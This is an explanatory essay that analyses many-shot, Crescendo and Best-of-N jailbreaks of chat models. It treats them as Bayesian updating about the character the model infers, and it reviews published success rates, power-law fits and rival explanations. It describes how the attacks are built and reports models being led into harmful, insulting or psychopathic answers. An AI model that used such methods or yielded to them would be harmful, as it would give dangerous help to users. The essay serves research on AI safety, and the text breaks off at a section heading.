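# Many-shot and multi-turn jailbreaks as gradual changes in the character a language model infers

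## The Assistant as an inferred character, and what gradual updating predicts

Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models, programs that developers train on a large amount of text to predict how a passage continues. Further training makes the model answer questions helpfully and refuse requests for dangerous help. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to do what it learned to refuse. Some jailbreaks rely on a single trick of wording. Others succeed more often as the prompt includes more examples of an assistant behaving badly, or as a conversation escalates turn by turn.

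The character-inference view is one explanation of how these jailbreaks could work gradually. It is easier to predict the next line of a dialogue with some idea of who is speaking, so a chat model may carry an estimate of the character whose lines it is writing. On this view, the Assistant, a helpful and harmless character, begins as by far the most probable candidate, and each bad example or turn shifts a little probability to other characters.

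### From text predictor to Assistant

A language model takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for every token that might come next, written P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ). To produce text, a program draws one token from that distribution, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes a simple way to turn this into a conversation, in which the user and the model take turns adding to one document. The document opens with a passage that the user never sees, laid out like a play. It contains a short description of the scene and the assistant's part, then some sample dialogue with a name in front of each speech. When the user types a question, the software adds it to the script, adds the assistant's cue, and has the model continue from there. Every earlier line from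 either side is therefore part of the input when the model writes the next one.

A base model, trained only to predict text, can already play the Assistant to some extent. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a paper written for Anthropic, describes an early prompt made up of fourteen sample conversations in which the assistant behaves well. After these, the most probable continuation of a fifteenth conversation is another helpful reply.

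Post-training makes the sample conversations unnecessary. Developers train the model on dialogues between a user and an Assistant, adjusting its weights (the numbers that determine its output) so that helpful, accurate replies become more probable and harmful ones less probable. They often use human ratings to choose which replies to reinforce. The model is still filling in the Assistant's lines in a script, and without the script, much of its earlier text-predicting behavior returns. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a bare request for a poem about cats, with none of the usual markers of a chat, the model treated the sentence as a fragment of a computer file and completed the file instead of writing a poem.

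Post-training permanently changes a model's weights. A prompt can also change what a model does, but only while the prompt lasts, and it leaves the weights unchanged. This is called in-context learning. A model shown several questions with answers that follow a pattern, and then a question alone, will usually answer according to the pattern. Each worked example is called a shot. Shanahan and colleagues describe this ability as carrying on "in the same vein", and they think role-play comes from it too, so a model that continues a list of translations in the same vein will also keep playing a character.

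### Two attacks that work by degrees

Many-shot jailbreaking fills a prompt with dozens or hundreds of invented exchanges in which an assistant complies with harmful requests, then ends with the attacker's actual request. A handful of exchanges has little effect, but the model complies more often as their number grows, so the attack became practical only once models could accept very long prompts.

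Crescendo uses a real conversation. The attacker starts with a request the model would not refuse, then asks for a little more each turn, building on the model's last reply, so no single message need look alarming. The model writes its own replies, unlike in a many-shot prompt, where the attacker fabricates them. On the character-inference view, that difference ought to matter.

### Where the view comes from

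*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) argues that a good text predictor has to infer what sort of author wrote a text, because text on the internet often contradicts itself but a single author is mostly consistent. To illustrate this, Andreas trained a small language model on 10,000 computer-generated short documents from an imaginary encyclopedia with three types of author. Type-A authors assert one set of propositions, type-B authors assert another, and type-O authors assert anything from either set, including contradictions. The documents weren't labeled by author type, but a simple classifier could identify the type from the model's internal state at the fifth token 98% of the time. When Andreas set the internal state to the average for type-A documents, the model produced type-A propositions 89% of the time. So the model's internal state contained an estimate of the author's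 type, and that estimate affected what the model wrote.

Three sharply distinct authors are an easy case, and Andreas says that real models infer such things far less cleanly. The point about timing still applies to real models. Unlike a human author, who has beliefs before writing, a model starts with no commitment to any set of beliefs, and information about the speaker enters the context "incrementally and stochastically", one sampled token at a time.

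Shanahan and colleagues applied this idea to dialogue. They call the model a simulator and the characters it produces simulacra, terms that had already spread online. They illustrate the idea with the game of twenty questions. If a user asks a model to think of an object, questions it, and then gives up, the model will name an object that fits all its answers. If it generates that last reply again, it may name a different object that fits equally well. Each answer narrowed a set of candidates, but the model never picked one. (They add that a model with private notes could write an object down and stick to it, which matters now that many assistants reason in text before they reply.) They suggest that characters work the same way, with the dialogue starting from a distribution over characters and gradually narrowing it. The opening description of the assistant is necessarily brief, and the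 conversation that follows can extend or overwrite it, so a user may coax the model, on purpose or not, into a role its designers never intended.

All of that concerns base models, as Shanahan and colleagues say. Marks and colleagues ask whether it still holds after post-training. Their answer has two parts, one about training and one about context, which are easy to confuse but need different evidence.

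*The persona selection model* holds that general text prediction teaches a model a distribution over personas, meaning characters with stable traits. This distribution includes many hypotheses about what the Assistant in a dialogue is like: helpful, rude, manipulative. Post-training updates the distribution, with each training episode serving as evidence. If developers train the model to answer input x with output y, hypotheses on which the Assistant would give that answer gain weight, and the others lose it. Marks and colleagues support this account with results known as emergent misalignment. Models that researchers trained only to slip security holes into code also expressed wishes to harm people. A character who sabotages code is more likely than most to be malicious in general. When the user's side of the training dialogues explicitly asked for insecure code, the wider effect disappeared,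 because a programmer who writes bad code on request has shown no malice.

*Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (2026) argues that if post-training selects from what the base model already holds, then questioning the base model should reveal a lot about the finished one, or, on the strongest version of this view, everything. Marks and colleagues don't go that far. They point to internal features that appear only after post-training, fewer than 1% in one study, many of them tied to refusal and similar habits. They also describe a coin-toss experiment in which a user's message offers two tasks, one that Claude Sonnet 4.5 likes and one that it dislikes, and leaves the result for the model to fill in. In one version the model gave a probability of 88% to the side that brought the pleasant task and 1% to the other, while its base model mostly stayed near even.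 The model was completing the user's message, not the Assistant's, so some of the Assistant's preference had carried over into the underlying predictor.

The half about context is much shorter. Training still leaves a distribution over characters, and the conversation conditions it further. On this account, many-shot jailbreaks work by supplying "overwhelming evidence that the Assistant complies with all requests". Marks and colleagues offer this as an illustration and report no experiment on it. The half about training does not establish it either. Whether a model selected its Assistant from ready-made characters or learned it from scratch, a prompt might or might not be able to shift it. Some of the evidence that Marks and colleagues survey does concern context. For example, *The Assistant Axis* proposes that post-training moves a model to one region of persona space but "only loosely tethers"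 it there. Most of the evidence concerns training, and training results such as emergent misalignment should count for rather little in an argument about jailbreaks.

Their sentence about many-shot prompts also doesn't specify what the model infers. The model might infer that someone other than the Assistant is speaking, or that the Assistant is speaking and is a character who complies with everything. The arithmetic is the same in both cases because probability moves from a harmless speaker to a compliant one.

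The view also does not cover every jailbreak. Researchers have used automated search to find strings of near-gibberish that make models comply with harmful requests. Marks and colleagues doubt that such strings are evidence about anyone's character. They regard these attacks as exploiting bugs, comparable to getting a novelist drunk to change how a character behaves.

### Bayes' rule on the scale of log odds

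"Shifting probability from one character to another" has an exact form. Suppose there are only two candidates: C, who complies with anything, and A, the ordinary Assistant. The prior odds for C are the probability of C divided by the probability of A before the model has read any examples. Each example then has a likelihood ratio: how probable that example is if C is speaking, divided by how probable it is if A is. Bayes' rule gives the posterior odds, after the examples, as the prior odds multiplied by all the likelihood ratios. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum:

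log [P(C | examples) / P(A | examples)] = log [P(C) / P(A)] + Σ log [P(exampleᵢ | C) / P(exampleᵢ | A)]

The sum is correct only if the examples are independent once the character is fixed. A hundred near-copies of one exchange would count for less than a hundred different ones.

Suppose the prior odds are 1 to 1000 and each example is 1.5 times as likely under C as under A. Each example is then weak evidence and would not be convincing on its own.

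| Examples | Odds for the compliant character | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1000 | 0.1% |
| 5 | 1 to 132 | 0.8% |
| 10 | 1 to 17 | 5% |
| 15 | 1 to 2.3 | 30% |
| 17 | about even | 50% |
| 20 | 3.3 to 1 | 77% |
| 25 | 25 to 1 | 96% |

The log-odds start at −6.9 (the natural logarithm of 1/1000) and rise by 0.405 with every example, but the probability rises unevenly. The first example raises it from 0.10% to 0.15%, which nobody would notice. The eighteenth adds the same amount of evidence and raises it by ten percentage points. A tester who tried five examples, then ten, then twenty-five would report that the jailbreak failed twice and then suddenly worked. An abrupt collapse is therefore not evidence against gradual updating.

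(The table shows the probability of a character. The probability of a harmful reply equals it only if C always complies and A never does. With less extreme characters the curve has the same shape between a higher floor and a lower ceiling.)

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) worked out the general case in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*. They write a model's distribution over text as a mixture, αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊, where P₋ is an ill-behaved component, P₊ is a well-behaved one, and α is the weight of P₋ before any prompt. Each further sentence of bad behaviour raises the log odds of P₋ over P₊ by β on average. As these sentences accumulate, the model's good behaviour falls along an S-shaped curve, reaching the midpoint after log(1/α)/β sentences. With α at one in a thousand and β at log 1.5, the midpoint comes after 17 sentences, as in the table.

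From this, Wolf and colleagues prove that if α is above zero, some prompt will bring out the bad component, and the length of that prompt grows only with the logarithm of 1/α. In the worked example, making the compliant character a thousand times less probable, at odds of one in a million, only doubles the number of examples needed to reach the halfway point, from 17 to 34.

How much this proves about real models depends mostly on β. The theorem assumes that each further sentence adds at least β of evidence on average, however long the prompt already is, though Wolf and colleagues show that a slow decline would also be enough. The theorem would not apply to a model whose updating levelled off. The mathematics also doesn't require the components of the mixture to be characters. As Wolf and colleagues point out, any distribution over text can be written as such a mixture, and the components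 could just as well be sources of training data as speakers. A jailbreak curve that fits Bayes' rule therefore supports updating between *some* pair of hypotheses, but it takes further evidence to show that those hypotheses are characters.

### The rival explanations

Four other accounts compete with character inference, and each would produce at least some of the same curves.

- The model may simply continue whatever pattern of questions and answers its prompt contains, with no estimate of a speaker involved.
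- The build-up may make the final request look harmless, so that the Assistant, still very much the Assistant, answers it by mistake.
- An attacker who keeps trying may get through by luck, since the model draws each reply at random.
- Safety training, which consists largely of short dialogues, may fail to reach into very long prompts, whatever those prompts contain.

### What the view implies

If a chat model does infer its character in this way, six predictions should follow. Some distinguish this view from its rivals much better than others do.

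The least distinctive prediction is that evidence accumulates. More examples should increase compliance, with its log odds rising steadily as long as the examples stay informative. G. (2026), in *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, provides limited evidence of something similar in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a post-trained model from Meta. G. had the model read, as the Assistant, texts it had written while playing a role, and measured its surprisal, which is higher for tokens the model gave a lower probability. Surprisal began well above the normal level and fell only as the model read more of the text. G. interprets the fall as the model gradually updating away from a strong initial belief that the Assistant is speaking. This is a reasonable interpretation, but the data are correlational, and surprisal would also fall if the model merely picked up the text's vocabulary and rhythm. Accumulation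 alone therefore can't distinguish character inference from pattern-following.

Training could also change either the prior or the strength of each example, which are separate quantities in Bayes' rule. Lowering the prior odds in the worked example to one in a million moves the halfway point to 34 examples. Keeping the original prior but weakening each example from 1.5 to 1.25 moves it to 31. A tester who recorded only the halfway point could hardly tell these two models apart. The lower prior shifts the whole curve to the right without changing its steepness, while weaker examples stretch the curve, so that an example near the middle adds under six percentage points instead of ten. The tester would need to see the whole curve to know what a round of safety training did. Wolf and colleagues found a hint that training can move the two quantities in opposite directions. Their estimate of β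 was about five times higher for a post-trained Llama 2 model than for its base model. If that is right, post-training made bad behaviour rarer but also easier to distinguish, so that each sentence of it counted for more. They leave this as a conjecture, with good reason, because nobody can extract the true bad component from a model and they substituted a copy of the model fine-tuned to behave badly.

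Characters have many traits at once, so evidence for one trait should also raise the probability of others that tend to go with it. Andreas describes an early case involving questions whose most common answer on the internet is wrong. With a standard prompt, a model answered about 38% of them truthfully. A prompt that introduced a careful "Professor Smith", along with answers to unrelated questions, raised this to 58%, and a prompt full of conspiracy theories lowered it to below 20%. Neither prompt contained any information about the test questions, only evidence about the person answering. For jailbreaks, this predicts that examples of one fault should bring out other faults selectively, favoring those that occur together in the people and characters of the training text, even where the examples look nothing alike. If the model were only copying patterns, the examples should instead bring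 out faults that resemble them. The Professor Smith result doesn't quite settle which explanation is right, because that prompt also described the goal of answering truthfully, so the model could have been following an instruction.

The best evidence of what the Assistant is like is what the Assistant has said, so it should also matter who is speaking. A user's foul language shows something about the user, and perhaps about the kind of story under way, but little about the character who replies. The same language from the Assistant should count for far more. Wolf and colleagues prove a version of this for conversations. A well-behaved reply from the model becomes part of the context and counts in favour of the good component, so an attacker working turn by turn needs more text in total than one who can put everything in a single prompt, and the excess grows with the amount the model itself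 has written. A refusal therefore makes the attacker's next attempt harder, while a partial concession makes it easier, which would account for the way Crescendo builds on the model's own replies. In the rival explanations, the speaker's identity has this role only by accident.

Earlier evidence should persist, because the terms in the sum don't fade when the subject changes. After 25 examples the odds in the worked case are 25 to 1, and one well-behaved reply that was 1.5 times more likely under the Assistant would only lower them to about 17 to 1, or 94%. Good text persists in the same way. Wolf and colleagues also prove that the amount of bad text an attacker needs grows in proportion to the length of any well-behaved passage before it. On the character-inference view, deleting the first nine turns of an attack that succeeded on the tenth should make a difference, whereas it wouldn't if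 the attacker had merely been lucky. The change can still be reversed, because contrary evidence can be strong. A character who complies with everything hardly ever refuses. If a refusal is fifty times more likely from the Assistant, a single one takes the odds from 25 to 1 down to 1 to 2, and the probability of the compliant character down to about a third. How far one refusal actually resets a model needs to be measured.

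Finally, some quantity inside the model should represent the estimate, rising and falling with the evidence. Andreas could find one in the toy encyclopedia. Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, looked for one in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They gave the model up to 128 statements that a person with a certain personality might make, followed by a cue for another, and recorded its internal state at the cue. They then expressed that state as a weighted mix of three directions, one for each of three personas. Each persona had a weight of one third before any statements, and the correct persona's weight rose to 0.95 by 128 statements. The weights look much like a posterior, but the fit allowed only three personas and forced their weights to add up to one. There was also no known correct posterior to compare them with, and the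 prompts contained no harmful requests. Yan and colleagues call the result qualitative, and they did not try to change the model's behaviour by adjusting this mix.

Their experiments on small models trained from scratch are more relevant to the first of the rival explanations. These models learned to predict sequences such as rolls of biased dice. Given dice from its training, a model inferred which ones it was seeing, with weights that tracked the Bayesian posterior. Given unfamiliar dice, a model whose training had been varied enough estimated the frequencies directly from the sequence. The two abilities occupied nearly perpendicular parts of the internal state. Erasing the part that recognised known dice removed all of the model's gain from context on those dice, but only 12% of the gain on new ones. Erasing the other part removed 96% of the gain on new dice and 4% on known ones. Recognising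 a familiar character would correspond to the first ability, and copying an unfamiliar pattern to the second. If chat models resemble these small ones, character inference and pattern-following may both contribute to the same jailbreak, in proportions that are still unknown. To measure them in a real attack, researchers would have to find the Assistant's share in the internal state, show that it falls as the bad examples accumulate, and show that raising it directly makes the model refuse again.

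## Many-shot jailbreaking: the 2024 measurements

Many-shot jailbreaking is a good way to test whether the effect of bad examples accumulates, because a researcher can change the number of examples and keep the final request the same. Anil, Durmus and colleagues did this in *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024), mostly with Anthropic's Claude 2.0 and with up to 256 examples. The models they tested are now several generations old, so the success rates are only of historical interest. The shape of the curves still matters to the argument about characters, as does the finding that harmless tasks produced the same shape.

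### The prompts and the three tests

Other researchers had already tried the attack with a handful of examples. The context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, then grew enough to fit many more. According to Anthropic's summary of the work, *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), it was about 4,000 tokens at the start of 2023, the length of a long essay, and a million or more in some models by April 2024.

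Anil and colleagues produced their examples with a "helpful-only" model, one trained to follow instructions but not trained to refuse harmful ones. They shuffled the exchanges and sent them with the real request as a single message. This required programming access to the model, since chat sites such as ChatGPT did not let users insert an invented history.

They used three kinds of test:

- Malicious requests, in four categories: violent or hateful content, deception, discrimination, and illegal or regulated goods. To sort replies into refusals and harmful answers they used Claude 2.0 itself, prompted with about a dozen labelled cases. It was right about 98% of the time on 2,000 replies that they had labelled by hand.
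- Yes/no questions on malign personality traits, taken from an existing dataset. Psychopathy was the main trait, and they also tested narcissism, Machiavellianism, a belief that the ends justify the means, and a drive to acquire resources.
- Insults. The 568 questions here were ordinary ones, about Cantonese opera or buying a guitar, and each example paired one with an abusive answer. Nothing was wrong with the request, only with the way the assistant replied.

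The tests with psychopathy questions used five models: Claude 2.0, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Meta's Llama 2 70B, and Mistral AI's Mistral 7B. The tests with malicious requests and insults used Claude 2.0.

### Success rates

Anil and colleagues report that the attack never works on Claude 2.0 with 5 examples and works consistently with 256. Their figures for malicious requests are more detailed but stop at 205 examples.

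| Examples | Violent or hateful | Deception | Discrimination | Regulated goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
| 8 | 0.4% | 1.2% | 0.8% | 0% |
| 16 | 0% | 5.9% | 2.0% | 0.4% |
| 32 | 3.9% | 18.4% | 8.2% | 11.7% |
| 64 | 13.7% | 36.7% | 33.2% | 31.3% |
| 128 | 28.9% | 51.2% | 64.5% | 39.8% |
| 205 | 39.1% | 72.7% | 67.6% | 57.4% |

So "consistently" means well short of always, at least for violent content. But the rates were still rising at the longest prompts Anil and colleagues tested, which ran to nearly 70,000 tokens.

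Insults took far fewer examples to elicit than answers to malicious requests. After about 8 examples, Claude 2.0 insulted users more than half the time, while at the same number it still refused nearly every malicious request. It took 256 examples for the rate of insults to pass 90%. On the psychopathy questions, about 128 examples were enough to elicit psychopathic answers from all five models, and with more examples they all gave those answers close to 100% of the time. Rates that high mean that the models had picked up what the examples had in common, because a model that had lost track of the conversation would guess, and guessing on a yes/no question would give the psychopathic answer only about half the time.

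Part of the team repeated the attack with separate code on HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests for comparing jailbreaks. With 128 examples, the attack succeeded on 31% of 200 requests to Claude 2.0. The best attack HarmBench's creators had tried on that model had a 2% success rate.

These results fit the least distinctive prediction of the character-inference view, that more bad examples mean more compliance. They fit less well with the simplest version of the arithmetic, in which every example adds the same amount to the log odds. For deception, the success rates in the table imply that each example added about 0.08 to the log odds between 16 and 32 examples, but only about 0.01 between 64 and 205. The increase per example also shrinks in the other three categories. Later examples may repeat what earlier ones had already shown. The slowdown may also come partly from averaging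 over requests that differ in difficulty. If each request has its own tipping point, the average rises more gradually than the curve for any single request.

### Why they also measured the probability of an answer

Success rates are of little use when success is rare. An attack may raise the chance of a harmful reply a hundredfold, from one in a million to one in ten thousand, but a tester who samples 500 replies with and without the attack will most likely see only refusals in both cases.

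For this reason Anil and colleagues also measured the negative log-likelihood, or NLL. They took a harmful answer written in advance and calculated how probable the model made it, without waiting for the model to produce it:

NLL = average of −log P(a\* | q₁, a₁, …, qₙ, aₙ, q\*)

Here q₁, a₁ and so on are the example questions and answers, q\* is the final question, a\* is the prepared harmful answer, and the average is over many random draws of the examples and the final pair. A lower NLL means a more probable answer. For a one-word answer, an NLL of 13.8 means a probability of one in a million, 9.2 means one in ten thousand, 0.69 means even odds and 0.01 means 99%. The measure also takes little compute, because a model processing a prompt with a hundred examples assigns a probability to every answer along the way, so a single pass gives a measurement at each number of examples.

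A drawback of NLL is that it scores one particular answer, while a model willing to comply could word a long answer in countless ways. The published NLLs are several hundred for malicious requests and a little over a hundred for insults, because each figure adds up the surprise at every token. Moving the model from a one-in-a-million chance of complying to certainty would lower such a total by only about 14. Any further fall has to come from the model learning to predict how these answers are phrased, not from it becoming more willing to comply. The yes/no questions largely avoid this problem because their answers are so short.

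*Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2025) accordingly treats NLL as a proxy for success. In one condition, where the attacker had to use made-up speaker labels, the NLL of the bad answers fell on all four datasets as examples were added. Yet on three of the four, the model still answered properly at the longest prompts that would fit. A falling NLL shows that the examples are affecting the model, but the attack can still be far from succeeding.

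### The power law

On every task, once there were enough examples, the NLL followed a simple curve:

expected NLL = C n^(−α) + K

Here n is the number of examples, and C sets the starting level. If K is zero, C is the NLL after one example. The exponent α sets how fast the NLL falls as examples are added, and K is the floor it would approach as the number of examples grows without limit. When K is zero, this power law is a straight line on a plot with two logarithmic axes. C sets the line's height and its slope is −α, so researchers speak of the intercept and slope of an attack. If K is above zero, the line bends and levels off. For a one-word answer, a K of 0.7 would mean that no number of examples could raise the probability much above one half.

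A hypothetical case shows what a constant exponent means for an attacker. Suppose K is zero, α is 0.5, and a one-word harmful answer has an NLL of 8 after one example, which is a probability of about one in 3,000. Each fourfold increase in examples then halves the NLL, to 4 after 4 examples, 2 after 16, 1 after 64 and 0.5 after 256, when the probability is about 61%. Each halving takes four times as many examples as the last, but adding more keeps helping the attacker until the context window is full.

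Now suppose the developer doubles C to 16 and leaves α alone. Solving the equation for n gives the number of examples needed to reach a target NLL of T:

n = (C / T)^(1/α)

Doubling C therefore multiplies the number of examples an attacker needs by 2^(1/α), which is four when α is 0.5 and sixteen when α is 0.25. Either increase could be a good defence for a model with a short context window. But context windows grew by a factor of about 250 in little more than a year, and Anil and colleagues found that combining the attack with another known jailbreak made harmful replies more likely at every length they tried, so attackers needed fewer examples. They concluded that a lasting fix would have to bring α close to zero or raise K, whereas the safety training they tested mostly raised C.

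C corresponds only loosely to the prior against a badly behaved character, and α only loosely to the weight of each example. In the two-character arithmetic of the previous section, making the compliant character a thousand times less probable added a fixed 17 examples to the halfway point. Raising C instead multiplies the number of examples needed to reach a given NLL. A power law also falls much more slowly once there are many examples. With two characters and equally informative examples, every example shrinks the remaining doubt by the same factor, whereas under a power law the number of examples has to double each time to shrink the NLL by a constant factor. To get this curve from Bayes' rule, we have to add an explanation of why later examples count for less.

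The plain formula also breaks down at the start. With no examples at all, n^(−α) is infinite, which would mean that a harmful reply to a bare request has a probability of exactly zero. Anil and colleagues got a better fit from what they call a bounded power law:

NLL = C (1 + n/n꜀)^(−α) + K

The new quantity, n꜀, is roughly the number of examples at which the prompt begins to have an effect. When n is far below n꜀, the bracket is close to one and the curve is nearly flat, starting from C + K. When n is far above it, the curve becomes the ordinary power law. The formula accurately described the psychopathy results, even at small numbers of examples, in a family of models older than Claude 2.0. We would expect a flat stretch followed by a steady fall if the examples gradually weakened a strong initial assumption about the speaker, but we would expect the same from any learner that needs a few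 examples to see what they have in common. Anil and colleagues also point out that a formula with an extra adjustable number will usually fit better.

Ackerman and Panickssery found the same law in a later chat model, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct (2024), with up to 48 examples.

### Kinds of harm and sizes of model

The four categories of malicious request started from different levels, but their exponents were similar. This is a little surprising if the model had to learn each category separately, since instructions for a fraud and a hateful tirade share little vocabulary. The model may be learning the same thing in each case, that this assistant does not refuse. Or the exponent may reflect how the model learns from examples in general and hardly depend on their subject. The similarity alone does not favour either explanation.

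Model size made more of a difference. Anil and colleagues attacked five models of different sizes from the Claude 2.0 family, all post-trained with reinforcement learning. The larger models had larger exponents and generally needed fewer examples to reach a given level of success. Anthropic tentatively explains this by noting that larger models tend to be better at learning from their prompts, at least on some tasks. If the attack relies on that ability, larger models should be more vulnerable to it.

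Even within the same paper, larger models do not always learn faster from context. On two harmless benchmarks, TruthfulQA and the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, Anil and colleagues fitted the results for models of up to 52 billion parameters with a formula in which size does not affect the exponent. Larger models' curves started and finished lower. The formula did not fit the results on the psychopathy questions, so the personality test may be one of the cases where larger models do learn faster.

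*Better and Worse with Scale* (2026) measured how strongly preceding text pulls a model's next word towards itself. Across seven models of 111 million to 13 billion parameters, this pull weakened with size when the text was meaningful and grew with size when it was random words. These models were small and the task was far simpler than a jailbreak, but the result is a reason not to attribute large models' vulnerability to their being more easily swayed by any preceding text.

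### Examples, or just length?

A prompt with 256 examples is also very long, and one rival explanation from the previous section is that safety training doesn't carry over to prompts of that length, whatever they contain. In *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested this on Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models, with prompts of up to 128,000 tokens. They used 50 requests that chat models refuse when asked directly, and counted successful attacks instead of measuring NLL.

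In their tests, attack success rose at around a thousand tokens or less, dropped, then recovered as the prompt approached the maximum length. When they filled the same space with 128 long examples, 512 medium ones or 2,048 short ones, success depended mainly on the length of the prompt and much less on the number of examples. The content mattered even less. On the Llama models, harmless questions with harmless answers and meaningless filler text both worked as well as harmful examples or better.

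These results are hard to reconcile with character inference. An ordinary answer to an ordinary question should hardly change the odds between the Assistant and a character who complies with everything, because both would give it. Placeholder Latin is not evidence about any speaker. A drop in success as harmful examples accumulate is also hard to explain, because all the evidence still favors the character who complies.

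But most of these prompts also opened with an instruction that pushed the model to misbehave. When Kim and colleagues used a harmless instruction instead, the early peak largely disappeared and the models mostly resisted, though a rise remained near the maximum length. Perhaps the opening instruction caused much of the effect, and the filler only weakened whatever normally keeps the model from following such an instruction. Length alone can't explain the 2024 results either, since a long run of examples from a single unrelated category of harm failed to jailbreak Claude 2.0. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B also behaved as the 2024 results suggest, with harmful examples producing more harmful replies than harmless ones did, but the post-trained version showed the reverse. Many-shot prompts may therefore work in more than one way, and a success rate at 128,000 tokens cannot be attributed to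 the examples without a control prompt of the same length.

### The same curve on harmless questions

The most important result for interpretation is that six standard question-answering tests, unrelated to harm, gave power laws like those of the jailbreak. Anil and colleagues measured how the NLL of the correct answer changed as they put more solved questions in the prompt. The tests covered logical reasoning (LogiQA), common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), ambiguous pronouns (Winogrande), trivia (TriviaQA), everyday common sense (CommonsenseQA) and claims about well-known people and things (CREAK).

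They concluded from this that there is "some evidence" that the attack and ordinary in-context learning work by related mechanisms. They supported this with a toy model in which a power law arises without any representation of a speaker. Anthropic goes a little further and says that many-shot jailbreaking can be seen as a special case of in-context learning. If so, the vulnerability is hard to remove, because a model that had stopped learning from bad examples might also have stopped learning from good ones, which users rely on constantly.

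A character-based reading fits some tests better than others. It fits the personality questions very well. Each example is in effect a line from a psychological questionnaire filled in by someone callous, and a hundred such lines share a trait of the person answering. But a model could reach the same score by learning to pick the callous option each time, without inferring a person behind it, so the success rates alone can't show which happened. The insult test is similar, since its questions range from opera to cookery and the only constant is the unpleasantness of the person replying.

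A model does not need to infer a character to answer trivia questions. Fifty examples with short, correct answers show that the task is to answer the next question correctly in a few words. Describing the examples as evidence of a well-informed, terse speaker adds nothing to the prediction. TruthfulQA is a partial exception because it consists of questions that people often get wrong, the kind on which the "Professor Smith" prompt made a model more truthful. Solved examples from TruthfulQA might well show that a careful person is answering.

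The simplest interpretation is that a model uses the examples in its prompt to infer where the next answer is likely to come from, and that a character is one of several things it can infer from them. Under this interpretation, the 2024 results are compatible with character inference but don't specifically support it, because the curve looks the same whether or not a character is involved.

The comparison is also loose because it involves two different models. Anil and colleagues ran the six harmless tests on the base model from which Anthropic made Claude 2.0, and the attacks on the finished chat model. On the character-inference view, an attack has to displace the Assistant character that the chat model was trained to have, and a base model has no such character. The similar curves show that learning from examples tends to take this form, but not that the chat model goes through the same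 process when it learns the answer format of a quiz as when it starts giving harmful answers. A closer test would have run both kinds of prompt on the same chat model and compared the exponents as well as the general shape of the curves.

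## Why a power law does not reveal its cause: the case of repeated sampling

The simplest version of the character-inference view does not predict the power law that Anil and colleagues measured. We can check this with the two-character example from the first section, which gives an exact NLL for every number of examples.

### The curve a two-character updater would produce

In that example the odds for the compliant character start at 1 to 1000, and each harmful example multiplies them by 1.5. If that character always complies and the ordinary Assistant never does, then after n examples

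NLL = log(1 + 1000 × 1.5^(−n))

While n is small, the second term inside the bracket is much larger than 1, so the NLL is close to log 1000 − n log 1.5, or 6.9 − 0.405n. This is a straight line on ordinary axes. The odds are even at about 17 examples, and beyond that crossover the second term is small. Because log(1 + x) is close to x when x is small, the NLL is then close to 1000 × 1.5^(−n). It decays exponentially, with each new example dividing it by 1.5.

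A power law with no floor divides the NLL by the same factor every time the number of examples doubles. This curve does nothing of the kind:

| Examples | NLL of the harmful answer | Divided by, since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.9 | |
| 10 | 2.9 | 1.7 |
| 20 | 0.26 | 11 |
| 40 | 0.00009 | about 2,900 |

Making the two characters less extreme doesn't produce a power law. *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024) derives the general formula for a Bayesian learner that chooses among fixed hypotheses. The formula implies that the NLL levels off above zero if the compliant character sometimes refuses, and that the curve may start with a flat stretch if the Assistant sometimes complies. In both cases, the NLL still approaches its final level exponentially. The formula also has a coefficient for how much each example counts, but changing it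 only stretches or compresses the curve.

In the many-shot measurements, the models ended up giving the psychopathic answer to the psychopathy questions nearly every time. This is well past any crossover, yet the NLL was still falling along a power law. The published curves therefore suggest that a chat model is not simply choosing between two characters based on equally informative examples.

One way to repair the view is to let later examples count for less. For the NLL to equal C n^(−α) beyond the crossover, the log odds have to grow as α log n, so the nth example can add only about α/n, and the hundredth example adds a tenth as much as the tenth. *Belief dynamics* models, which a later section covers, use a milder discount. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) lets the total evidence grow as a power of n. The other way is to leave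 the updating unchanged and attribute the curve's shape to averaging. A published many-shot curve is an average over many requests, and an average can have a different shape from every curve that goes into it. Repeated sampling is the best-documented case.

### An attack with nothing to accumulate

Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, sent chat models the same harmful request up to 10,000 times, with small random changes to the text each time, and stopped when they got a harmful reply. Each attempt was a fresh prompt with no record of the earlier ones, so the model could not have updated on them.

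They used 159 requests from HarmBench. Asked once, with no changes, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave a harmful reply to 0.6% of them. It had answered 41% after 100 attempts and 78% after 10,000, while GPT-4o reached 89% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 50%. These are all 2024 models, and the rates matter here only for how they grew. For most of the models they grew according to

−log(average success rate) = a N^(−b)

where N is the number of attempts. It is the same kind of curve as in many-shot jailbreaking, with attempts in place of examples. The fit was good enough to forecast from. Using only the first 1,000 attempts, Hughes and colleagues predicted the success rate of the full attack with an average error of 4.6 percentage points across text, images and audio.

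Luck seems to have played a large part, since a successful prompt produced a harmful reply only about 20% of the time when it was sent again. But the random changes also raised success rates. Across 500 attempts on text requests, the rates for the three models compared were 3.5 to 22 times higher with the changes, presumably because they made the replies more varied.

When Hughes and colleagues combined repeated sampling with harmful examples in the prompt, the number of attempts needed for a 74% success rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from about 6,000 to 274. The examples must therefore have raised the chance of success on each attempt, which retrying alone doesn't do. Both attacks produce a power law even though they work differently.

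### How exponentials average to a power law

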